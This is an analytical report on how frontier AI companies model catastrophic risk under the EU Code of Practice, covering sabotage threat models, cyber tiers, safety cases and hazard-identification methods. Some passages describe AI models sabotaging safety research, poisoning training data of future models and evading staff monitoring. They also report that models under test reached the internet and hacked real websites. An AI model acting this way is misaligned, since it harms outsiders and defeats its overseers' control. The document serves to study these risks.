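Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers four threats: sabotage by AI models, automated research that speeds up dangerous technologies, known chemical or biological weapons, and novel ones. It does not cover cyber offence, so it does not address the hospital attack. Anthropic does not present the report as complete for legal purposes and says it will meet any further regulatory requirements in separate documents. Its website lists a Frontier Compliance Framework next to its main safety policy. The AI Office may therefore receive more information than the public does.

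Sabotage, the threat closest to what the Code calls loss of control, gets the longest treatment. A model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with them in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for instance by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic assesses eight pathways, such as poisoning the training data of future models. It also gives some of the conditions that affect the likelihood, judging that sabotage would be very unlikely if models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people reviewed all their work, but "highly plausible" if models did the work of senior engineers with little oversight.

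Anthropic describes the likelihood only in words, as "very low but not negligible". On severity, it prioritises sabotage that could raise the probability of a global catastrophe by, for example, half or more. This increase is relative, so it means little without the baseline probability. Most of the evidence is grouped under four claims about the model, including that it has no dangerous, consistent goals of its own and that it could not have undermined the tests for them. Readers can see which tests support which claim, but the claims apply across pathways and don't correspond to steps in any one of them.

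In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The August report is also more formal. A long commentary by the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes its main claims. Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds and factors the risk from each like this:

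risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents

It then rates the factors, some of them together:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance and harm | Would the company or others prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in many situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and present only in some situations | Low expected harm, with less confidence | Likely |

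The formula requires multiplying probabilities, which can't be done with verbal ratings. In the middle row, if "very unlikely" means 5% and prevention fails four times in ten, the chance of unprevented harm is 2%. If it means 0.1%, the chance is 0.04%. Both readings are reasonable, and they differ by a factor of 50. thezvi accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that it is useful, since nobody knows how to measure its terms. Anthropic seems to have had the same difficulty. It says that the claims together imply a "very low" risk from the eight pathways, but that it chose "low" because it had become less certain.

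Between risk reports, a company can argue that a new model poses little risk by comparing it with one it has already assessed. In July, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new worrying properties. This approach is quick and sensible for a modest upgrade, but a model that is no more capable overall can still be better at the one step needed to cause harm, and any mistake in the older assessment carries over to the new one.

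### OpenAI on cyber offence

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of how the company meets the Code. OpenAI (2026) published it in May and describes an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, as still the foundation of its approach. For cyber offence, the newer document sets three tiers:

- Tier 1 covers help no better than public resources, and may include material assistance with known methods of attack.
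- Tier 2 starts when the model gives small organisations substantial uplift, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets.
- A model in Tier 3 can, with tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets.

OpenAI says its risk modelling informs its risk evaluations before release, and that it estimates severity and probability for cyber offence, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. The framework's chapter on risk contains neither the steps of a cyber scenario nor the estimates. It does state the important assumption that a single round of testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. It links evidence to the tiers through test scores fixed in advance, which can trigger further work such as expert attempts to misuse the model. The final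 decision is a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so an outsider can't tell which result would have changed it.

OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation, the fourth specified risk, as exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. It lists no tiers for this risk, although the Code calls for measurable ones.

Much of this practice predates the Code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the Code's third draft with documents from more than a dozen companies, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon. For most of the safety and security measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. The paper stresses that this does not indicate legal compliance. A passage about risk modelling also would not show how well a company does it. Whether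 a shared practice counts as state of the art is a separate legal question.

### What a threshold can miss

Capability thresholds are based on what a model can do, but harm also depends on who uses it, against whom and how often. A low-skilled group could plausibly attack a hospital successfully with a model that stays within OpenAI's first tier, because a hospital with an unpatched server is not a hardened target and fake emails are a known method of attack. If such groups made 400 attempts a year instead of 40, the invented figures would give 17.4 extra successful attacks instead of 1.74, with no change in the model's test scores.

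A company's definition of severe harm can also obscure the total harm from many smaller incidents. OpenAI's example is a model that materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A hundred hospital attacks that each killed two people would cause 200 deaths but would not fit that example.

A capability threshold does not need to measure harm. If an attack can't succeed without some ability that the model lacks, the company can rule out the model's contribution and ignore the later steps in the pathway. This is the best argument for the approach. In fault-tree terms, the argument holds when "the model supplies this ability" belongs to every minimal cut set.

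But this requires knowing the cut sets. Criminals who buy a stolen password need no help getting into the network, and an AI model that is useless at intrusion might still tell them which backups to destroy. The experiment with the 100 novices would not detect this. A company can only say which ability is necessary after it has traced the routes to the harm, so every threshold depends on a risk model, even if nobody has written it down. For example, in May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". According to thezvi, the new wording covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts. He finds this a reasonable main scenario but worries about the other paths.

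Showing that a model lacks an ability is also difficult. If a test result is only a lower bound, as OpenAI assumes, a poor score cannot by itself prove inability. A company therefore needs a margin between the score that raises concern and the level at which harm becomes possible. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not give confident predictions for such a margin, and that some of its tests had left out basic ways of improving a model's answers, such as letting it reason step by step. OpenAI treats a threshold as crossed whenever it can't rule this out. This approach is cautious, but companies will have to use it more often as models improve.

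Once a model has crossed the capability threshold, the company can no longer argue that the model is unable to cause the harm. It must then argue that its safeguards work. How much they achieve depends on how many attackers try to get round them and what those attackers do next, and the company did not have to analyse either while the model was below the threshold.

The February ratings suggest that even an inability argument can leave considerable doubt. Anthropic judged that its best model could not yet help anyone make novel chemical or biological weapons, and rated that risk "low", with substantial uncertainty. For known weapons, it relied on safeguards instead and rated the risk "very low but not negligible". The higher rating for novel weapons may simply reflect how much worse they could be.

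### How a safety case works

In February, Anthropic said that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for AI that automates AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but still published a full argument about the risk of sabotage, which was in effect a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026) note that safety-critical industries have historically used such arguments to show that a system is safe enough.

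For the hospital attack, a very small one might look like this:

- *Claim:* offering the model on the company's website does not noticeably increase successful attacks on hospitals by low-skilled groups.
- *Argument:* such groups fail mainly because they can't get into the network, and the model doesn't help them get in.
- *Evidence:* records of failed attacks, and the experiment with 100 novices.
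- *Defeater:* the novices had one afternoon, while a criminal group can keep trying for weeks.

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. This one weakens the evidence, and the company could answer it with a longer experiment. The stolen password is more damaging because it breaks the argument. Even if the evidence is sound, the difficulty of getting in no longer stops the attackers. A confirmed series of attacks carried out with the model's help would contradict the claim itself. If the company can't answer a defeater, it has to narrow the claim or drop it.

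In its August report, for example, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, that many of these would happen where the company is monitoring, that staff would notice at least one, and that they could then stop it. thezvi objects that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted a large review. This doesn't refute the argument, because an evaluation is not ordinary internal work, but Anthropic now has to explain why its staff would notice next time.

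Another defeater comes from The Next Web, which reports that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for eleven months of contractors' chats. For known weapons, the February report relied partly on filters that block dangerous answers, and that part of its argument could not apply to chats that bypassed them. STPA is designed to find this kind of failure.

Outside reviewers can also find defeaters if the company gives them access. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, with access to some unpublished material, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its "very low" rating, partly because of weaknesses in the overall argument. The section is five pages long, compared with 45 for sabotage. METR criticised the support for the rating, so the risk may still be very low. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes rules for external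 review, and since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, has been able to request one. According to thezvi, it had not requested one for the August report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the transparency of such reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

A safety case is more structured than a narrative, so a critic can attack the claim, the argument or the evidence separately. It is still not a risk model, because its author starts from the conclusion that the system is safe enough and looks for support, while a risk modeller starts from a hazard and works out what could follow. The small case above omits probability, severity, monitoring, backups and patients.

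The two work well together, however. If the company builds its argument on the fault tree for the hospital attack, it needs evidence that the events in each minimal cut set are unlikely to happen together, or that the model does not make them more likely. The company can find defeaters in its own argument by looking for cut sets that lack this evidence.

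## Whether the hazards of an open-ended model can be listed completely

A company can search its fault tree for cut sets that lack evidence, but it will find only those already in the tree. The stolen password got into the hospital tree because a reviewer happened to think of it. When millions of people use a model for their own purposes, nobody can be sure that the reviewers have thought of every hazard.

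A nuclear reactor has a fixed design, so its engineers know what it is for, who operates it and how its parts connect. Risk management normally begins by stating the product's intended use, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, and most standards for AI were written for systems with a narrow purpose. A provider cannot state the intended use of a model that summarises medical notes for one customer and writes software for the next. Other companies will also connect the model to tools that do not exist yet.

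Because a list of hazards may be incomplete, the total from a risk model is at best a lower bound. If the pathways on a signatory's list add up to €30 million of expected damage a year and its limit is €50 million, the signatory is within the limit only if the missing pathways add less than €20 million. The €30 million may not be a lower bound if the signatory has overestimated a listed pathway or counted it twice.

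### Prompts that widen the search

Appendix 1.3 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's web edition, lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (tendencies to behave in some way) and 13 affordances and other sources of risk, such as access to tools. An analyst can ask how each entry could contribute to a harm. From "Number of business users", for example, an analyst might infer that hundreds of hospitals could come to rely on the same model for scheduling, so that one fault would disrupt them all without any attacker.

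The Code calls these lists non-exhaustive, and it defines a source of risk as a factor that may act alone or in combination with others. The 37 entries form 666 pairs and 7,770 groups of three. The hospital attack requires three: offensive cyber capabilities, removable safeguards, and a vulnerable environment. No team will carefully examine thousands of combinations, so each has to choose some, and may pick the ones it already worries about.

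Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP), which chemical engineers developed for their plants, make the search more systematic. A team states how one part of a process should work and then applies a fixed set of guide words to that statement. For the intention "the output filter checks each answer before the user sees it", a few of them might give this:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible consequence |
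|---|---|---|
| No | The filter crashes and answers go out unchecked | A group gets help that the filter would have blocked |
| Part of | The filter checks the text but not an attached file | The file contains a working tool |
| Late | The check finishes after the user has read half the answer | The first half is enough |
| More | The filter blocks more than it should | Hospital security staff cannot get help with repairing a flaw |

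The last row is the least obvious, because people who worry about misuse rarely think of a strict filter as a hazard. But the guide words only prompt the team, whose members still have to imagine the deviation and judge whether it is credible. Primatech's *Completeness of Scenario Identification in PHA*, a safety consultancy's note on hazard analysis in process plants, makes this point about all such methods. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) cites earlier experiments in which HAZOP found 89% of the hazards it was designed to look for, but only 71% of those that appeared in accident reports. Supporters of STPA claim it finds more, but there is little evidence for this.

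### A taxonomy for sampling hazards

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) accept that it is impossible to list every way AI could cause harm, and propose sampling the hazards systematically instead. They think a mediocre answer to the right question is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one, so they deliberately give up depth for breadth.

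The taxonomy has four categories: what the system can do, what it knows, what its surroundings allow it to do, and where harm can occur. Each is divided in stages down to individual hazards, for five levels in all. The taxonomy is meant to be complete only at the upper levels. The hazards at the bottom are examples, and assessors have to add their own.

For each entry, the assessors imagine the highest level it could plausibly reach while everything else stays the same. In the hospital case, they might imagine a model with the same hacking skill but much wider access to outside systems. The model could then carry out steps that previously needed a person, and the number of criminal groups would matter less. The assessors also consider harm from what the system does well and what it does badly, and they can examine pairs of entries for combined effects.

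Analysts trace pathways to harm in both directions. Forward tracing starts from a feature of the system, such as hacking skill, and follows it to a harm. Backward tracing starts from a harm and looks for its possible causes. For example, urgent patients may wait too long because of an attack, or because a scheduling assistant makes unnoticed mistakes. An analyst who only traced forward from hacking skill would miss the scheduling assistant.

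Assessors place each scenario in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands, ranging from above 1 in 10 to below 1 in a trillion. A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. Broad bands avoid false precision, but the uncertainty grows with each step in a pathway. If each of three steps has between a 1 in 100 and a 1 in 10 chance, the whole pathway has between a 1 in a million and a 1 in 1,000 chance.

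For each part of the system, the final report card shows the highest risk level among its scenarios, which keeps a serious risk from disappearing in an average. The result is therefore wrong if the list omits the worst hazard, even if it includes every other one. Omitting 50 minor hazards would not change the result.

The framework is probably the most thorough published attempt to cover the hazards of a general-purpose model, but there is little evidence yet that it finds more of them than other methods do. The tool is a spreadsheet in early user testing. Experts who reviewed the framework liked the two-way tracing, but Wisakanto and colleagues leave studies of its coverage for later. Jackson and colleagues call the approach robust and defensible, but their group includes Wisakanto, so the assessment is not independent.

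### Estimating how many hazards are missing

Safety analysts can estimate the number of hazards by *capture-recapture* if two teams search independently. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by tagging and releasing one catch and counting how many tagged fish turn up in a second.

Suppose one team finds 20 hazards and another finds 25, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so it probably found about half of all hazards. Since it found 25, there should be about 50. In general, if the teams find *n*₁ and *n*₂ hazards and share *m*, the estimated total is:

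*N* = (*n*₁ × *n*₂) / *m* = (20 × 25) / 10 = 50

Together the teams have found 20 + 25 − 10 = 35, so about 15 are missing.

Caseley and colleagues used the overlap between two hazard lists to estimate the total number of hazards in a real project. Two contractors were competing to supply the UK Ministry of Defence with equipment for a land vehicle. They worked from the same requirements and safety standard, and spent almost the same number of hours on three related safety tasks (344 and 350). Halfway through the phase, one had listed 45 hazards and the other 33, with 22 in common. This gives an estimated total of about 67, of which they had found 56 between them. One had missed inadequate ventilation and the other excessive vibration. At the end of the phase, the lists had 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common, for an estimated total of about 47, of which they had found 46.

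The later result is encouraging, but it concerns a far simpler product than an AI model. Some of the early gap arose because the contractors had designed different equipment. A different auditor also matched the two lists the second time, and matching takes judgement. For example, one contractor's "human error" corresponded to three separate entries on the other's list. In the example with 20 and 25 hazards, the estimated total would be about 63 if a strict auditor accepted only 8 matches, and about 42 if a lenient one accepted 12.

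For AI models, the estimate is likely to be too low for several reasons. The most important is that some hazards are easier to find than others. Suppose a model really has 100 hazards. Each team has an 80% chance of finding each of the 20 easy ones, but only a 10% chance of finding each of the 80 hard ones. On average, this happens:

| | Hazards | Found by each team | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
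| Easy | 20 | 16 | 12.8 |
| Hard | 80 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Total | 100 | 24 | 13.6 |

The formula gives an estimated total of 24 × 24 / 13.6, or about 42 hazards. The teams have found 34 different hazards, so they would conclude that they are missing 8, when they are missing 66.

The teams may also be less independent than they look. If both start from the Code's appendix and have read the same papers, they will share ideas and blind spots, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. If they instead divide the work, they will share few hazards and the estimate will be too high. A hazard that neither team could have recognised does not affect the calculation. The formula also assumes that the total stays fixed during the search, but a provider may give its model new tools the following month.

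One competent workshop can miss many risks, even in a clinic whose daily routine is well known. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) describes two workshops held on the same day to find risks in a clinic for patients on blood-thinning drugs. Each had five staff from matching professions. One group answered "what if" questions about each step of the clinic's work, such as what would happen if nobody obtained the list of patients, and found 61 risks. The other used a version of FMEA and found 72. Each group found fewer than half of the other's risks. If they shared 30, the formula gives a total of about 146, and a smaller overlap gives a higher total. The FMEA workshop lasted three times as long and involved different people, so the study cannot show which method is better.

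A count also treats all hazards alike, so the 15 missing ones in the first example could be trivial or include the worst. Even experts who find the same hazard may disagree about how severe it is. The defence contractors gave 23 of their 35 shared hazards the same severity, but in two cases one contractor rated a hazard catastrophic and the other rated it negligible.

### Checking the list against incidents

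Comparing a hazard list with incident records can reveal omissions without a second team. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* describes hospital staff who analysed how treatment with two antibiotics could go wrong. They left out missed doses, the failure most often reported in their own organisation's incident database.

A comparable check became possible for AI models in 2026, when models being tested acted on real computer systems outside the test. The Code's list of risk sources, published a year earlier, has no entry for testing itself. Its group of affordances and other sources includes "the context in which the model is made available on the market", but models are often tested before then. Elsewhere the Code warns that giving evaluators deeper access can endanger the model's security. That warning concerns harm to the model's owner, whereas the systems affected in these incidents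 belonged to outsiders.

A careful analyst could still have found the hazard. The list includes access to tools and poor infrastructure security, and the Code's first recital calls for assessment over the model's whole life, including development. A HAZOP team could have applied the guide words "other than" to the intention "the model acts on the practice network" and quickly arrived at a model that acts on some other network. But guide words help a team vary an intention it has already written down, so somebody would first have had to propose studying the test, and people tend to think of a test as a safeguard rather than as an activity that needs safeguards.

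Signatories have to consider serious incidents and near misses when they identify risks, so their lists of hazards should now include testing. This corrects one omission after the event, but there is no record to check the lists against for a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Deciding with an incomplete list

Aviation has long faced this problem. A paper on the website of EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, acknowledges that declaring hazard identification complete is difficult. People who accept this still disagree about what a company should do next.

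A company can allow for hazards it has missed. The Code invokes the precautionary principle for risks that cannot be fully assessed from the available data, and it requires a safety margin that accounts for the assessment's limits. The limits it lists include the historical accuracy of similar assessments, which a company could measure. Suppose 20 hazards came to light in the year after its last release, and 14 of them, or 70%, had been on its list. Dividing the €30 million estimate by 0.7 gives about €43 million, still below the €50 million limit. This adjustment is crude because it assumes that missing hazards carry as much risk on average as listed ones, and a single overlooked catastrophe would make it worthless. It is still more defensible than setting the allowance for missing pathways to zero, as SaferAI's nine cyber models do.

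Open-ended testing is meant to reduce the number of unknown hazards, and the Code requires it specifically to look for unexpected behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, because testers often miss flaws, particularly if they have little access or time. Finding a hazard is useful only if somebody acts on it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives one company 10% on this criterion because its process for adding hazards found in testing covers only kinds of risk it had specified beforehand. The review recommends that companies do new modelling when they find a new kind of risk, including modelling of other areas it might affect. After the 2026 incidents, testers also need to show that their own testing is safe.

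Wisakanto and colleagues set no general threshold for ending the search, but tell assessors to record why they have sampled each part of the taxonomy sufficiently before moving on. A numerical rule would be harder to manipulate, but it would be safer to use one only as a reason to continue a search, never to justify ending it. For example, a company might stop once capture-recapture suggests that it has found 80% of the hazards, slightly below the roughly 85% that Caseley and colleagues consider a reasonable result early in a project. The teams in the example with 100 hazards would pass that test, with an estimated 81% found, when they had really found about a third. The company should also record where it has not looked. Taylor, in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, a study of a chemical plant, argues that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and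 which remain uninvestigated. This standard is more achievable than completeness, and a reviewer can check it.

Fixed guarantees of the kind Touzet and colleagues propose reduce the dependence on a list of causes. If the computer that runs a test has no connection to any outside network, the model cannot reach outside systems through a network, whether or not anyone foresaw why it might try. The provider still has to keep the computer disconnected and decide which outcomes to rule out, but the list of outcomes is much shorter than a list of causes. The approach works best for risks that a physical barrier can stop. It offers little protection against harmful manipulation, because a provider cannot disconnect a chatbot from its users.

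## Whether structured risk models do better than expert narrative

A company has to estimate the risk from the hazards it has found, even if it knows the list is incomplete. An experienced security specialist could read everything about the hospital case, think for an afternoon and write that the AI model will probably lead to one or two extra successful attacks a year. The risk model, using the invented figures from earlier, gives 1.74. If both estimates lead to the same release decision, the company needs some other reason to build a risk model.

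"Better" can mean more accurate, more consistent or easier to criticise. A method is accurate if its estimates come close to what happens, and consistent if different analysts who apply it to the same case get similar answers. It is easy to criticise if readers can find a mistake and say how to correct it. A method can have one of these qualities and lack another. For example, if every company copied the same wrong figure for how often hospital staff open phishing emails, their estimates would be consistent but inaccurate.

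### Why detailed stories seem likely

People often judge a combination of events to be more probable than one of those events alone, which cannot be true. Psychologists call this error the *conjunction fallacy*. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting conference in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

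This result probably applies to AI risk better than most, because the professionals were judging a rare political event without useful statistics. A narrative about the hospital attack becomes more convincing but less probable if it adds that the intruders find the backups because an administrator reused a password.

Detailed stories can seem more likely than they are, and multiplying the probabilities of their steps corrects this error. If each of six steps has an 80% chance, the whole sequence has a 26% chance, which is lower than most people would guess. A flowchart without probabilities is also a detailed story, so a company that draws one and then rates the risk by intuition may still overestimate that pathway.

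### When breaking down an estimate helps

Decomposition, or estimating the parts of a quantity and combining them, can make an estimate more accurate or less accurate. Suppose a specialist's direct estimate of yearly damage is typically wrong by a factor of 10, and the company instead asks for estimates of four components and multiplies them. If each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 2 and the errors are independent, some errors will cancel out and the result will typically be wrong by a factor of about 4. If each is instead typically wrong by a factor of 4, the result will typically be wrong by a factor of about 16, which is worse than the direct estimate. If all four estimates are double their true values, the errors don't cancel out and the result is 16 times too high.

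MacGregor and Armstrong tested decomposition in *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994) on questions with known answers. They reanalysed two older studies and collected 1,078 new estimates from 280 people on ten problems. Decomposition improved accuracy when the answer was an extreme and highly uncertain number. On other problems, it often made estimates less accurate.

In the hospital case, splitting up the estimate of yearly damage across Europe might improve it. The chance that a group gets into a network, which the examples put between 0.2 and 0.6, is not extreme, so splitting it into finer steps could easily make the estimate worse. This is only a guess at how the findings apply, because the researchers could look up the answers to their questions, and no attacker was changing those answers.

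Supporters of formal models can also cite many studies comparing statistical formulas with clinicians' judgement. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 such studies of health and behaviour. Formulas and other mechanical rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%.

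This evidence is strong, but it concerns a different problem. A hospital that wants to predict which patients will return within a month can fit a formula to the outcomes of thousands of past patients. Analysts of AI-assisted catastrophes have no comparable record. A risk model filled with experts' guesses resembles the hospital's formula but lacks the data that make such formulas accurate. It does share their smaller advantage of giving the same answer whenever an analyst enters the same figures, while a specialist may judge the same file differently later in the day.

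### The branches that people didn't miss

A fault tree can also make its readers overconfident. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this with trees for a car that fails to start. The full tree had branches such as the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, plus one for "all other problems". Participants divided 100 imagined cases among the branches, and those who saw the full tree put about 8 under "all other problems".

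Another group saw the tree without three branches, to which the first group had assigned 39 cases in total. This group should have put about 47 cases under "all other problems", but it put only 14 there, which means people noticed about a sixth of what was missing.

Fischhoff and colleagues found that experienced mechanics also failed to notice omissions, and that splitting one branch into two made people think it was more important. A company could therefore influence a reviewer without changing any facts, by showing phishing attacks as three branches and failures of its own safeguards as one.

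*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) later tested three explanations for the missing probability. It found that the ease with which causes come to mind is a broad threat to such estimates, and that ambiguous categories add to the problem.

Most adults can name several reasons why a car won't start. Reviewers of an AI risk model know much less about what could be missing, so they will probably be worse at noticing omissions. The finding may apply less to the people who build a tree, since the participants received a finished one. It also doesn't show that narrative is better, because the experiment did not compare the two. A narrative that never mentions stolen passwords gives readers no more reason to think of them than a tree without that branch does.

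As a simple precaution, reviewers can therefore write their own list of causes before they look at the company's tree, and then compare the two.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

The best evidence on consistency comes from European exercises in which several teams analysed the same chemical plant. In the first, from 1988 to 1990, 11 teams reached very different results (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, *ASSURANCE*, 2000), but the organisers could not trace the causes in enough detail. They therefore ran a second exercise, ASSURANCE, from 1998 to 2001.

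*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports an exercise in which seven experienced teams, including Britain's safety regulator and the consultancy Det Norske Veritas, analysed an ammonia storage plant. The teams received the same documents, visited the site together and could question the staff. Six teams then estimated how often each of 11 accidents would happen, while the seventh instead counted the barriers against each accident.

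The first estimates differed by up to four orders of magnitude, partly for mundane reasons. One team considered 10 metres of the pipeline that feeds the plant, and another considered 1,000. Only some teams allowed for the hours when equipment stood idle. Teams also used different failure databases, or took different figures from the same one.

The organisers then fixed the pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries, and the teams recalculated. For five of the accidents, the highest estimate divided by the lowest changed like this:

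| Accident | Teams' own assumptions | Shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch pipe ruptures | 20,000 | 6 |
| A 4-inch pipe near a pressurised tank ruptures | 6,800 | 44 |
| The arm that unloads ships breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 615 |
| The arm that unloads trucks breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| A truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

Lauridsen and colleagues write that the remaining differences were mostly within one or two orders of magnitude, except for the truck's unloading arm, but their own figures show gaps of more than two orders of magnitude for three other accidents. For the truck's tank, the disagreement grew after the teams adopted shared assumptions, because one team's new estimate was more than 600 times its old one.

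The estimates for the truck's unloading arm show how decomposition can go wrong. One team divided the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves, a flange is defective, or somebody connects the flanges badly. It found failure data only for the first and guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of its total. Without that team's outlying estimate, the highest would have been about 40 times the lowest. However, nobody knows the true frequency, and trucks do sometimes move at the wrong moment, so that team might have been the only one to take a real danger seriously.

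The teams agreed much better on the ranking of the accidents. With shared assumptions, all six ranked an accident at the ship's unloading arm as the most frequent, even though their figures for it differed by a factor of 615. Jackson and colleagues suggest that risk models can agree on the ranking of safeguards even when their totals differ, and this result from another field gives the idea some support.

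The team that counted barriers reached almost the opposite ranking. It ranked an accident at the ship's unloading arm among the least likely, because several independent failures would have to coincide. Lauridsen and colleagues point out that counting barriers ignores how strong each one is. A signatory that draws a bow-tie without estimates could make the same mistake by treating four weak filters as safer than one offline backup.

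The differences mattered for decisions. One rule for planning land use around a plant depends on how far a lethal concentration of gas could reach if a pressurised tank ruptured, and the answers ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. But large disagreements may be tolerable if every estimate falls on the same side of a limit. All the teams that calculated the danger to the surrounding population found it above the limit used in the Netherlands, although their estimates for an accident expected once in 100,000 years ranged from 20 to 2,000 people affected. The organisers had invented an unusually dense population around the plant.

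Teams may also underestimate their own uncertainty. Lauridsen and colleagues report that in an earlier exercise on the reliability of technical systems, each team's error range was much narrower than the spread between teams. The range from a Monte Carlo simulation has the same weakness if a single team chose the structure and the inputs. A provider could check this by asking a second team to model its most important pathway independently.

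This does not prove that prose would have been more consistent, since no team wrote a free narrative. The teams' use of words hints that it would not have been. They meant different things by labels such as "likely event" and "catastrophic event", and by the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank. Some assumed that all the ammonia escaped into the air at once, while others assumed that an outer concrete wall would hold it. If the seven teams had written essays, they could all have called a rupture "unlikely" without anyone noticing that they were describing different accidents.

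Common rules seem to help more than the choice of diagram. *Benchmark risk analysis models*, a Dutch comparison of five sets of tools, found that most results were within a factor of ten of one another. There were few differences for events listed in the "coloured books", the Dutch manuals of standard methods and data, but larger ones where the method was less established. AI has no such manual. If someone wrote one now, companies' estimates would agree more closely, but any mistake in the manual would appear in all of them.

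Chemical engineers assessing ammonia hazards had decades of failure records and did not have to account for an adversary looking for weak points in the plant. Analysts of AI risk have neither advantage, so their estimates will probably differ at least as much. If two signatories sent the AI Office estimates that differed by a factor of 100, the office could not tell whether one AI model was more dangerous or one team was more pessimistic.

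### The missing test on AI

A direct test would randomly assign experts to two groups. One group would estimate a risk as a whole and explain its reasons, while the other would estimate each step of a pathway. The organisers would then compare both sets of estimates with what happened. No published study appears to have done this for risks from AI. The track record of Cooke's classical model doesn't answer the question, because the model is a method for weighting experts, regardless of whether they estimate a whole risk or a single step.

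There are no outcomes to check a whole risk model against, so Jackson and colleagues suggest *partial validation*, which means testing one part of it with an experiment. For example, the earlier table assumes that groups get into a hospital's network 30% of the time without the AI model and 45% with it. If a trial with novices gave 30% and 60%, the company would have to correct that row. The trial would not test the number of attempts or the length of an outage, so the total could still be badly wrong.

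Researchers could also compare the two approaches on events that happen every year, such as reported ransomware attacks on hospitals. That would be a fair test for ordinary cybercrime, but a less informative one for kinds of attack that nobody has carried out before.

In the meantime, there is a reasonable case for asking experts to estimate total damage directly, because they can then allow for how attackers and hospitals react. Simply multiplying the estimates for each step leaves out these reactions, which could change the total more than a better estimate of one step would. However, a broad question leaves experts more room to picture different attacks.

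The six-step method's developers would like to compare the two approaches but have lacked the time and the money to pay experts. Without waiting for a formal study, a company can ask the same panel for both kinds of estimate and investigate any difference. For example, the table might give 2.7 successful attacks a year while the panel directly estimates 10, and one expert might explain that early successes would attract more groups. The company can then calculate that, at the same success rate, 10 successes would take about 150 attempts a year instead of 40, and ask the panel whether that many is plausible.

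### Criticism and revision

The remaining argument for structure is that an explicit model is worth having even if it is no more accurate than expert narrative, because other people can find its faults and its authors can fix them. Supporters often cite the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which critics attacked heavily but whose methods survived.

The ammonia exercise is more direct evidence. For the 10-inch pipe, the teams' estimates differed by a factor of 20,000. Because the teams had written down their assumptions, the organisers could see that some of the disagreement was about the pipe's length and how often it was in use. Once the teams agreed on those points, the factor fell to 6.

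But the teams agreed on that pipe partly because the organisers told them what to assume, and closer agreement did not show that the new estimates were more accurate. The exercise also took three years and several workshops, while an AI company may release several models in one year. A signatory's risk model might get one outside reviewer with two weeks to read it.

The experiment with the car also suggests that critics will comment on the branches of a detailed tree and say little about what it leaves out. Experts may accept every figure in a model but reject the total because they disagree with how the company combined the figures. If the company asks them only about the individual figures, it will wrongly record that they agree with the total.

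Reviewers can criticise prose assessments too. METR could challenge Anthropic's February report without a fault tree, but because the report's rating was verbal, METR could not say how much the estimate should change, as a reviewer of the hospital table could.

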